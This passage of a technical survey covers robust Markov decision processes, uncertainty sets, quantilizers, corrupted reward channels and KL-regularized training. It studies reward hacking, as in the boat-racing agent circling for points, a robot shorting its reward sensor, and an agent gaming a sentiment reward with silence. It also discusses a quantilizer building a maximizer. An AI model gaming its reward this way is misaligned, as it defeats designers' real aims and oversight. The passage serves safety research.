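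Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set of models is rectangular, at least after one adds all the averages of its members. The equation takes the worst case separately in each state, so it cannot represent links between states. Anyone who applies it to a set with such links is in effect using the smallest rectangular set that contains the original. The resulting guarantee is still valid, but it may be much lower than the one the original set supports, and the agent may choose a more cautious policy than its designer intended.

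### How pessimism compounds

Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single failure ends it. The best estimate of the chance of failure is 1% at each step, but anything from 1% to 5% is plausible. Under the nominal model, the agent completes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. If the opponent can choose freely at each step, it picks 5% every time, and the probability falls to 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. If it can pick 5% at only two steps, the probability is 0.95² × 0.99⁸, or 83%.

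| Steps | Nominal model | At most two bad steps | Every step may be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| 50 | 61% | 56% | 8% |
| 100 | 37% | 34% | 0.6% |

The range for each single step is the same in the last two columns. If at most two steps can be bad, the worst case stays at about 92% of the nominal figure however long the task is. With a rectangular set, the worst case approaches zero as the task gets longer, so an agent using that set would turn down the hundred-step task for a sure 5% of the task's reward.

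Whether the rectangular figure is too pessimistic depends on why the estimates might be wrong. If each step has its own separate source of error, the steps are very unlikely to all be bad. For example, if each of the ten steps had an independent 10% chance of being bad, two or fewer would be bad 93% of the time, and all ten would be bad once in ten billion times. But if a single fault, such as a badly calibrated sensor, could raise the chance of failure at every step, then the rectangular figure of 60% is the correct worst case.

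A shared cause can also help at one step and hurt at another. Suppose a sailor crosses a bay and comes back the same day. On each leg the wind blows from the east with the same probability *p*, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise from the west. An east wind causes a loss of 10 on the way out, and a west wind causes a loss of 10 on the way back. The expected loss is 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is 10 whatever *p* is. A rectangular set allows a different *p* for each leg, so the worst case is a 70% chance of a headwind in both directions, with an expected loss of 14. If taking a ferry means a loss of 12, a sailor who plans with the rectangular set takes the ferry, even though the expected loss from sailing is only 10.

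In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed sets for the case of separate errors, which they named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice. These sets let the transition probabilities depart from the nominal model at most *k* times along any path. At each step the opponent sees the agent's action and either keeps to the nominal probabilities or uses one of its departures. Grand-Clément shows how to solve such problems by treating the number of departures so far as part of the state. This makes *k* + 1 copies of every state, and the enlarged problem is rectangular again. The agent can also become bolder as the opponent runs out of departures. In the ten-step task, if two of the first four steps were bad, the agent's worst-case chance of getting through the other six is 94%, compared with 74% under the rectangular set.

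The method's weakness is that the agent has to know when a departure has happened. An agent that has just got through a step usually can't tell whether its chance of failing was 1% or 5%. It can recognize a departure if it ends up in a state the nominal model rules out, but most departures are less obvious. The same authors later generalized the idea to *k*-rectangular sets, where anything learned about some states leaves at most *k* different sets of possibilities for the rest. An ordinary s-rectangular set has *k* = 1, and a limit of two departures gives *k* = 3. With these sets too, the agent has to see the past transition probabilities themselves, not only the states they led to. Grand-Clément adds that some of these sets need a very large *k*, and that it is unclear how to extend the approach to tasks with no fixed end.

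A similar difficulty arises for agents that judge a policy by conditional value at risk, which is equivalent to assuming an opponent who can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor. In a task with many steps, an outcome is a complete history, so the limit applies to the product of the changes across all steps. The opponent's options at each step therefore depend on its earlier changes, so the set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation doesn't apply directly.

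### Sets built from shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to reduce the pessimism by modeling shared causes. In their sets, every transition distribution is a weighted average of a small number *r* of underlying distributions, called factors. The weights are fixed and known for each state and action. The opponent chooses each factor from its own set, which is why these sets of models are called r-rectangular. For example, a doctor might model patients' health with one factor for recovery and another for relapse. The recovery factor might have a weight of 80% for a mildly ill patient and 30% for a severely ill one. If relapses turn out worse than expected, the outlook worsens for both patients, but by different amounts.

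Goyal and Grand-Clement gave an efficient algorithm for these sets and showed that there is always a deterministic optimal policy. In two numerical examples, the factor-based policy had better worst-case return, return under the nominal model and empirical performance than the s-rectangular policy. They concluded that factor-based sets are less conservative.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang later found that linking the states does not explain the difference. Their result applies when rewards depend only on the current state and action, as they do in the 2018 model. Every memoryless policy then has the same worst-case value over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it, and the best policies are the same too. A factor is a distribution over next states, and the future value of a next state doesn't depend on where the agent came from. The version of a factor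 that is worst for one patient is therefore worst for every patient whose transitions use it, so an opponent that could choose separately for each patient would still choose the same version for all of them.

So the better results in 2018 must have come from the range of distributions that the factors allowed within each state, and a designer could also have written that range as a rectangular set. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that this undermines the practical case for non-rectangular sets of this kind.

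The equivalence fails when rewards depend on the next state, as in the sailor's problem, because the same wind is then good on one leg and bad on the other. The links matter in that case, but evaluating a fixed policy becomes NP-hard even with a single factor. Grand-Clément's notes contain a proof of this, found by OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Factors are distributions over a finite list of states. A drone or a robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list a separate range for each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a few complete transition models, such as simulators with different settings. In each state, the plausible distributions are mixtures of these models' predictions for that state. A supply chain planner could use one model each for low, normal and peak demand.

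Li and colleagues' method needs only samples from each model, and its memory use doesn't depend on the size of the state space. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many samples, which is about the best possible rate. Earlier methods for continuous states had such guarantees only if the set of models was small or the agent was short-sighted. The new method also approximates the values with a simpler function, which introduces an error that more samples don't remove.

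These mixture sets are s-rectangular, so the opponent can choose a different mixture in each state. If one simulator has an east wind and another a west wind, a drone has to plan for a headwind whether it flies east or west. The sets contain only mixtures of the listed models, so a planner whose models go no higher than peak demand is not protected against higher demand.

### Sets smaller than confidence regions

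All of this leaves open how large the range for each state and action should be. The usual answer is a confidence region, which contains the true distribution with high probability. A common version is a ball around the observed frequencies, with distance measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. Its radius is

$$\psi_{s,a}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}}\,\log\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

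where *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, *n*ₛ,ₐ is the number of times the data show action *a* in state *s*, and δ is the permitted chance that any of the balls misses the truth. With 20 states, 2 actions, 100 observations of each pair and δ at 5%, the radius is 0.64. The opponent can then move up to 32% of the probability to the worst next state, and it can do so for every state and action.

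Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that this is more than a guarantee requires. Let *v̂* be the values the agent has computed for its own policy, and *p*\* the true distribution. The guarantee holds if, in every state and for the action the policy takes there,

$$\min_{p\in C_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\hat v(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}p^{*}(s')\,\hat v(s')$$

In other words, the set has to contain some distribution that is at least as bad as the true one when judged by the computed values. This is enough because, by the inequality, updating the computed values once with the true transition probabilities doesn't lower any state's value. Further updates don't lower any value either, because raising the values of the next states never lowers the value of the current one. Repeated updates converge to the policy's true values, so these are at least as high as the computed ones.

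The true distribution always satisfies the condition, but so do many others. Suppose three next states have values of 0, 5 and 10, with true probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The true expected value is 7.5. A model with probabilities of 25%, 0% and 75% has all three probabilities wrong, but its expected value is also 7.5. A set containing only this model would give a valid bound.

A confidence region guarantees more than the agent needs. It bounds every policy at once, though the agent will follow only one. Its bound would also hold even for values chosen with knowledge of the true distribution, but the agent computes its values from the data alone.

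Using this freedom isn't straightforward, because the computed values and the right set depend on each other. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, deals with this by trial and error. It assumes that the agent has a Bayesian posterior, meaning a probability distribution over transition models that combines prior beliefs with the data.

1. Start a list with one guess at the values.
2. For each state and action, use samples from the posterior to find how low the true expected next value could plausibly be, for each guess on the list.
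3. Build the smallest ball that reaches down to that level for every guess on the list.
4. Solve the robust problem with these balls. If they are also large enough for the new values, stop. Otherwise, add the new values to the list and go back to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, the guarantee holds with the chosen probability. It may never stop, in which case the agent can use an ordinary Bayesian confidence region wherever the check still fails.

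Petrik and Russell compared RSVF with Bayesian confidence regions and with balls like the one above, in four simulated problems. They measured how far the guaranteed return fell short of the best possible return, and how often the guarantee turned out to be false. In the simplest problem, a single action led to one of five states with values from 1 to 5, and the target was 95% confidence. The guarantees from both kinds of confidence region were never false in 200 simulated data sets, so they were too cautious. RSVF's guarantee was false about 5% of the time, as intended, and was closer to the best possible return. The test favored the Bayesian methods, since the researchers drew the true model from the prior that those methods used.

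The ranking was the same in an inventory problem and in two full Markov decision processes, the standard RiverSwim test and a problem of controlling a growing population. The Bayesian regions were much better than the standard balls when the prior was informative, but only slightly better in RiverSwim, where the prior was uninformative. RSVF improved on both. But even RSVF was still too cautious in the two full processes, where its guarantee was never false. This is partly because the method divides the permitted 5% or 10% chance of error among all the states and actions, then lets the opponent choose the worst case for all of them at once. Petrik and Russell expected that moving beyond rectangular sets would help.

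RSVF's smaller sets are also less reusable. A confidence region still supports a guarantee if the agent's rewards or policy change, but a set fitted to one policy's values may not, in which case the agent would have to build a new one.

The shape of a confidence region can matter as much as its size. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, kept the requirement that the set contain the truth but changed how they measured distance. An error in the probability of a state with an unusually high or low value counted for more, and an error about a middling state counted for less. The resulting set is narrow in the directions that affect the agent's return and wide in those that don't. They tested it on RiverSwim at 95% confidence, with 100 observations of each state and action:

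| Type of set | Guaranteed return, unweighted | Guaranteed return, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, sum of differences | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Bayesian, largest difference | 2,210 | 17,943 |
| Hoeffding, sum of differences | 490 | 655 |
| Bernstein, sum of differences | 490 | 490 |
| Hoeffding, largest difference | 490 | 7,156 |

The Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities are two standard ways to set the radius without a prior. All three unweighted sets of this kind gave the same guarantee of 490, which is presumably the lowest possible, however large the set is. Changing the weights raised the guarantee more than ninefold for the first Bayesian set but did not raise it for the Bernstein set. The weights come from a rough estimate of the values in one task, so a set shaped for that task could give a much lower guarantee in another.

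## Sets of hidden costs: quantilizers

The sets in the last two sections cover doubts about how the world behaves, but the agent treats its losses or rewards as correct, and designers can get those wrong too. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It got its highest score by moving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race.

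Quantilizers are agents designed for this problem. Jessica Taylor proposed them in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the actions people usually take in the same situation and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by stated utility, which is the score its designers wrote down. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, instead of always choosing the action with the highest stated utility.

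The fraction refers to probability, not to the number of actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, has an example that makes this easy to see, although it is not about quantilizers. A language model can give three answers to a question. A good answer has a true quality of 0.9 and a fair one 0.6, and the model gives each 49% of the time. The remaining 2% of the time it gives a trick answer with a quality of only 0.4. The reward for training the model is slightly wrong, so it gives the trick answer 0.64, the good one 0.62 and the fair one 0.48. A quantilizer that used the model as its base distribution would do the following:

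| Fraction *q* | Good answer | Fair answer | Trick answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| 2% or less | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

At *q* = 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in the base distribution. The average reward rises with each row of the table, while the true quality rises and then collapses.

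### The plausible set and the guarantee

Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost *c*(*a*), so that its true value is the stated utility *U*(*a*) minus *c*(*a*). The designers don't know the costs, but they believe that the average cost of acting according to the base distribution *D* is at most some number *k*. The plausible set then contains every cost function that fits this belief:

$$C=\{\,c:\ c(a)\ge 0\ \text{for every } a,\ \ \mathbb{E}_{D}[c(a)]\le k\,\}$$

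Each scenario is one cost function. The set can include any pattern of costs, even an enormous cost on a single action, as long as people would rarely take that action.

The quantilizer's guarantee follows from one property. Because it keeps a fraction *q* of the base distribution and rescales it to add up to 1, it never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, then

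$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c(a)]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{k}{q}$$

The expected cost is therefore at most ten times the base cost at *q* = 10%, and at most a hundred times at *q* = 1%. The same bounds apply to the chance of a disaster, even if the designers don't know what the disaster would be, because each action's probability of causing it can be treated as that action's cost. If a person doing the task would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% would cause one at most one time in 10,000.

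Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee. Consider any strategy *S* and ask which cost function in the set is worst for it. An opponent would put the whole cost on the action whose probability *S* has raised by the largest factor. If the base distribution takes that action with probability *D*(*a*), its cost can be as high as *k*/*D*(*a*), so the worst-case value of the strategy is

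$$\mathbb{E}_{S}[U(a)]-k\,\max_a\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}$$

The cost depends only on the largest factor, so if that factor is 1/*q*, the agent can raise the probabilities of other good actions by the same factor without increasing the cost. It gets the most stated utility by raising the probability of the best action to this limit, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does exactly this, so for any strategy there is a quantilizer whose worst-case value is at least as high.

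An action with zero probability under the base distribution can have unlimited cost, because it adds nothing to the average cost under that distribution. Carey points out that this defeats many methods that mix optimization with imitation. For example, an agent might pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behavior. If actions vary continuously, that exact action has zero base probability, so its worst-case value has no lower limit.

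Conditional value at risk also uses a factor of 1/*q*, which limits how far an opponent can raise the probabilities of bad outcomes. In a quantilizer, the factor limits how far the agent itself can raise the probabilities of the best actions. A smaller *q* loosens both limits, so it makes an agent that uses conditional value at risk more cautious and a quantilizer bolder.

The right *q* depends on *k*. Suppose stated utility is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the base distribution, and *k* is 0.5.

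| Fraction *q* | Average stated utility | Highest expected cost | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice is 10%. If *k* were four times as large, it would be 20%. If stated utility were nearly the same for all actions, imitating would be best, since selecting the top actions would add risk and gain almost nothing.

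### Hidden effects that can be good or bad

Actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. People walking through a building to fetch a parcel may glance at the fire doors, a benefit nobody thinks to include in the stated utility. A quantilizer that always takes the quickest route loses this benefit. Carey asked which strategy has the best guarantee when an action's hidden effect can be positive or negative and averages at least −*k* under the base distribution. The answer depends on which effects have a limit.

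Suppose hidden benefits can't exceed some number *b*, but harms can be of any size. Quantilizing is still the best strategy, with imitation as the special case of *q* = 100%. The guarantee is weaker, though, because unnoticed benefits in the base distribution may be offsetting unnoticed harms. One can treat every shortfall from *b* as a cost. These costs are never negative and average at most *k* + *b* under the base distribution, so the earlier proof applies, and the expected hidden effect is at least

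$$b-\frac{k+b}{q}=-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,b$$

In the example with *k* = 0.5 and *q* = 10%, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 lowers the worst-case value from 90 to 81.

If harms are limited to *b* and benefits have no limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximizing or pure imitation. Maximizing can lose at most *b*. An opponent can make a quantilizer lose just as much by putting a harm of *b* on every action in the top fraction and keeping the base average acceptable with large benefits on the actions the quantilizer has dropped. The quantilizer then does worse than maximizing because its average stated utility is lower. With the numbers above and harms of up to 20, maximizing guarantees 80, a quantilizer with *q* = 10% guarantees 75, and imitation guarantees 49.5. If harms could reach 60, maximizing would guarantee only 40 and imitation would be best. Any other strategy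 amounts to a mixture of imitation and something else, and its guarantee can't exceed the better of those from pure maximizing and pure imitation.

When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other strategy must take some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. Suppose people turn left half the time and right half the time, and an agent turns left 51% of the time. If turning left has a hidden cost of a million and turning right has a hidden benefit of a million, then on average people break even and the agent loses 20,000 per turn. Replacing the million with larger numbers increases this loss without limit.

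This last case is a serious problem for agents that act in the wider world, where an ordinary action can have large, unpredictable long-term effects, good or bad. To rely on a quantilizer there, its designers would have to argue that people's usual actions don't bring large benefits that the stated utility misses and the quantilizer might stop providing.

In 2019 Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks. The agents learned from recordings of people, and their stated reward was deliberately wrong:

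- In Mountain Car, the reward was for being far to the right, while the real aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot got its reward for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay up and travel far.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game score, but the designer wanted the agent not to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

In all three tasks, agents trained only to maximize the stated reward scored well on it and badly on the real aim. The quantilizers did better than these maximizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% did much better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Quantilizing helped most in Hopper even though only Pinball met the theorem's conditions, since its hidden effect could never be positive. The theorem concerns the worst hidden cost, and a particular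 task may have a much milder one. The quantilizers were also only approximate, because they had to learn the top fraction from a limited number of recordings.

### Many steps

The bound covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes each choice in a series separately, the factors multiply. With *q* = 10%, a particular sequence of six actions can become 10⁶ times as likely, so a sequence that people would follow one time in a million could become certain.

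The agent could instead treat a complete plan as one action and sample from the best fraction *q* of plans. The factor is then 1/*q* for the whole task, but this leaves little room for improvement. Sampling from the best thousandth of plans is about as selective as making ten yes-or-no decisions, even if the plan has a thousand steps.

The agent can do better if it knows something about how costs arise. Suppose the total cost is the sum of the costs of each step, and each step's cost depends only on the action at that step. Quantilizing every step then multiplies the expected total by at most 1/*q*, however many steps there are. The factors of 1/*q* from different steps can multiply together only for costs that depend on a combination of actions.

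Quantilal policies extend this idea to Markov decision processes. The assumption is that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each state the agent visits, with later ones discounted. The penalties can be anything that isn't negative, provided their average under a trusted base policy is at most *k*. What matters is then how much time a policy spends in each state. Let *Z*_π(*s*) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state *s*, and *Z*_D(*s*) the share for the base policy. A quantilal policy achieves

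$$\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)]-k\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_D(s)}\Big)$$

where *R* is the stated reward. If the base policy has a robot beside a busy road 1% of the time and the new policy has it there 5% of the time, the opponent can make the hidden cost at least 5*k*.

In general, a quantilal policy doesn't amount to sampling from a top fraction, because the agent can't freely choose its mix of states. It may have to pass through other states to reach a good one. But with ordinary discounting, there is always a quantilal policy that needs no memory, though it may need to randomize. An algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time.

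The set of penalties isn't rectangular, because all the penalties share one budget and a high penalty in one state leaves less for the others. Links like this between states make robust Markov decision processes hard to solve when the transition probabilities are uncertain. But here the agent knows the transition probabilities, and for a given set of penalties the expected cost is a weighted sum of the time spent in each state, so linear programming can handle the whole problem. The guarantee still depends on each penalty belonging to a single state. If the harm comes from visiting two states in a certain order, the description of a state has to include enough of the past to show that this happened.

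### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which the reward an agent observes may be wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

Everitt and colleagues proved that, without a limit on the errors, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. For every possible world, there is another in which the true rewards are reversed but the agent observes the same readings. A policy that does well in one does badly in the other, and the agent cannot tell which one it is in.

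They then assumed that only a small share of states can be corrupt and that high rewards are common. The second assumption means that, if rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 30% of states have a true reward below 0.3, at most 40% have one below 0.4, and so on. They also assumed that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Their agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays in it.

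If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states are above that threshold, so the agent's chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 0.1/3.2, or about 3%. When it picks an uncorrupted state, it earns at least 0.97, so its regret per step is at most about 0.06. This is the same as the quantilizer's bound when all states are equally likely in the base distribution.

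Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to give a reward of 1 but gave nothing. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilizers with Q-learning, a standard way to learn which actions earn the most reward, and with a "softmax" version that randomizes more. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

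| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better when there were several goal tiles, but their results varied widely from run to run. With one goal tile, high-threshold quantilizers did little better than softmax.

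It also matters what the agent samples from. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to a corrupt state and the other leads to a good one. Choosing an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while choosing between the two states at random does so only half the time. Sampling from all high-reward policies has the same problem as sampling actions, because many of these policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state by different routes. Everitt and colleagues' general method therefore groups policies by the states that supply their reward and ensures that different groups rely on different states. The method requires evaluating every policy, so they presented it only as a theoretical construction.

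They note that in the boat-racing game, going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer that gave up about 20% of the score could therefore choose from a wide range of strategies that win races.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The theorems take the base distribution and its average hidden cost *k* as given, but designers have to supply both. If they underestimate *k*, the guarantee is wrong by the same factor. *k* is hard to estimate from experience, because a rare disaster may contribute most of the average without ever having happened. A designer can also keep lowering *q* and see the reward improve each time, with no warning before the quantilizer starts choosing mostly bad actions. In the table of three answers, the reward kept improving as the quality fell.

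The most natural source of actions for a quantilizer is a model trained on human behavior. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to write what a good person would do, sampling many answers and returning the best. This gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. With *n* samples, the agent is at most *n* times as likely to return a given answer as the model is to produce it in a single sample, because the agent can only choose from the answers it sampled.

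The post's main objection is that this approach may not be worth the trouble. A plan to solve quantum chemistry and a plan to take over the world may both be very unlikely under the base distribution, so sampling enough to find one makes it easier to find the other. Drawing 1,024 samples also takes 1,024 times the computation of drawing one, yet is only as selective as ten yes-or-no decisions. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant as an alternative to maximizers for tasks where the base distribution is safe and a little selection is enough, not as a way to make the underlying model safer. The commenter thinks the bigger danger is that the training data are not safe to begin with.

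A very accurate model of a person causes a different problem, because it might predict a single action with near certainty and leave the quantilizer nothing to choose from. One proposed fix is to collect the person's predicted choices under slightly different circumstances, such as when the options are listed in a different order or the person has just thought of a random word. This probably works for most decisions, but a small change can affect the quality of some choices. For example, a slightly colder room could lead to a worse decision about whether to take a jacket.

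Imitation can also fail because the agent and the person have different skills. In an example from *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles but not by human methods, so its imitation of a human solver usually gets the puzzle wrong. A quantilizer based on that imitation is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless *q* is tiny.

Another objection is that a quantilizer might build a maximizer, since it has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers and a maximizer might serve its stated utility very well. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building maximizers is rare in the base distribution. The 1/*q* bound supports this answer only if building them really is rare, so it would give less protection to a quantilizer that imitates software engineers who build optimizing systems for a living.

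### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models use a looser version of the same idea. They train the model to earn a high reward but penalize it for moving away from a base model, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives the formula for the policy that such a penalty favors:

$$\pi(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

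Here *y* is an answer, *r* is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy has no fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become. If β is 0.1 and one answer scores 1 point more than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The KL divergence measures the average logarithm of the change in probability, while a quantilizer limits the largest change. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures with the KL divergence at one point and the quantilizer's limit at the far end. Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 1% gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). To allow the same change, a quantilizer would need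 a *q* of 0.01%.

A finite KL divergence ensures that actions with zero probability under the base model stay at zero, but a learned model rarely rules anything out completely. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from this problem and shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't ensure staying close to the person it imitates.

Suppose a person never deletes a client's files, but an imitator trained on that person's behavior assigns deletion a probability of 0.001. The imitator is still very close to the person, since the KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the KL divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes files and the person never does. With *q* = 1%, a quantilizer that uses the imitator as its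 base distribution could delete the files up to 10% of the time.

More training data would make the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns new ones. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves, and more weight to those with shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward. The second hypothesis needs a somewhat longer program, so it starts with less weight. But because both make the same predictions until the event occurs, data collected before then can't change their relative weights.

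When the event occurs, the agent can follow the second hypothesis. The resulting KL divergence has an upper bound that depends on how simple the reward and the event are to describe, but not on how long the agent behaves this way. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So a KL limit has to be fairly tight to prevent the agent from nearly maximizing its reward, and designers can loosen it only very slowly as data accumulate.

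Switching to another measure of distance doesn't easily solve the problem. With a limit on total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely, even if the base policy copies the trusted person perfectly.

To see whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the agent's base model. A separate program rated the sentiment of the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) could be at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

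The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few silent turns. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and more reward.

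Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of conversations and rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to turn a one-in-22,000 event into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the base model.

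In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small budget to steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would hardly ever engage in. The theorem also relies on the best way to earn reward usually being simple, which the experiment doesn't establish. Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian imitator, too. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when the models it still considers plausible disagree.

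## Sets of world models the agent still believes: pessimistic Bayesian agents

The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend grew out of work on agents that pursue a reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent, whose scenarios are whole world models. A world model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history, so it can describe a world that never returns to the same state. Cohen and Hutter object that robust Markov decision processes need a fair estimate of the transition probabilities in every state, which an agent could get only by entering the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

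Their agent starts with a prior probability for each world model on a list, which may be infinite, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total.
3. It applies the maximin rule to the models it kept, measuring each policy by its expected discounted reward.

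Suppose a program treats a town's water and must use either the usual chemical or a new one. Values run from 0 to 1, and 0 means no reward ever again.

| World model | Posterior | New chemical | Usual chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: both work | 70% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cold water: the new one works badly in winter | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrosion: the new one ruins the pipes | 7% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad batch: the usual one is contaminated | 3% | 0.9 | 0 |

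An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, gets 0.74 for the new chemical and 0.58 for the usual one, and picks the new one. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on β:

| β | Models in the set | New, worst case | Usual, worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Normal | 0.9 | 0.6 | New |
| 80% | Normal, cold water | 0.4 | 0.6 | Usual |
| 95% | Normal, cold water, corrosion | 0 | 0.6 | Usual |
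| 98% | All four | 0 | 0 | None |

At β = 98%, each chemical is worthless in some model, so the agent cannot rank them. No model makes both worthless, and choosing between them by tossing a fair coin would have a worst-case value of 0.3. But Cohen and Hutter let the agent choose only among deterministic policies, and their safety proof relies on this restriction. An agent that could toss the coin would have a 50% chance of using the new chemical, which it would have refused at β = 95%.

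### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Let *E* be such an event, μ the true world model and *w*(μ) its prior probability. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes *E* for the first time. Either *E* never happens, or it first happens when a mentor is choosing the action. The constant *c*_E depends on the event. Designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it, but a program must be able to recognize it from the history within the computing limits that apply to the world models.

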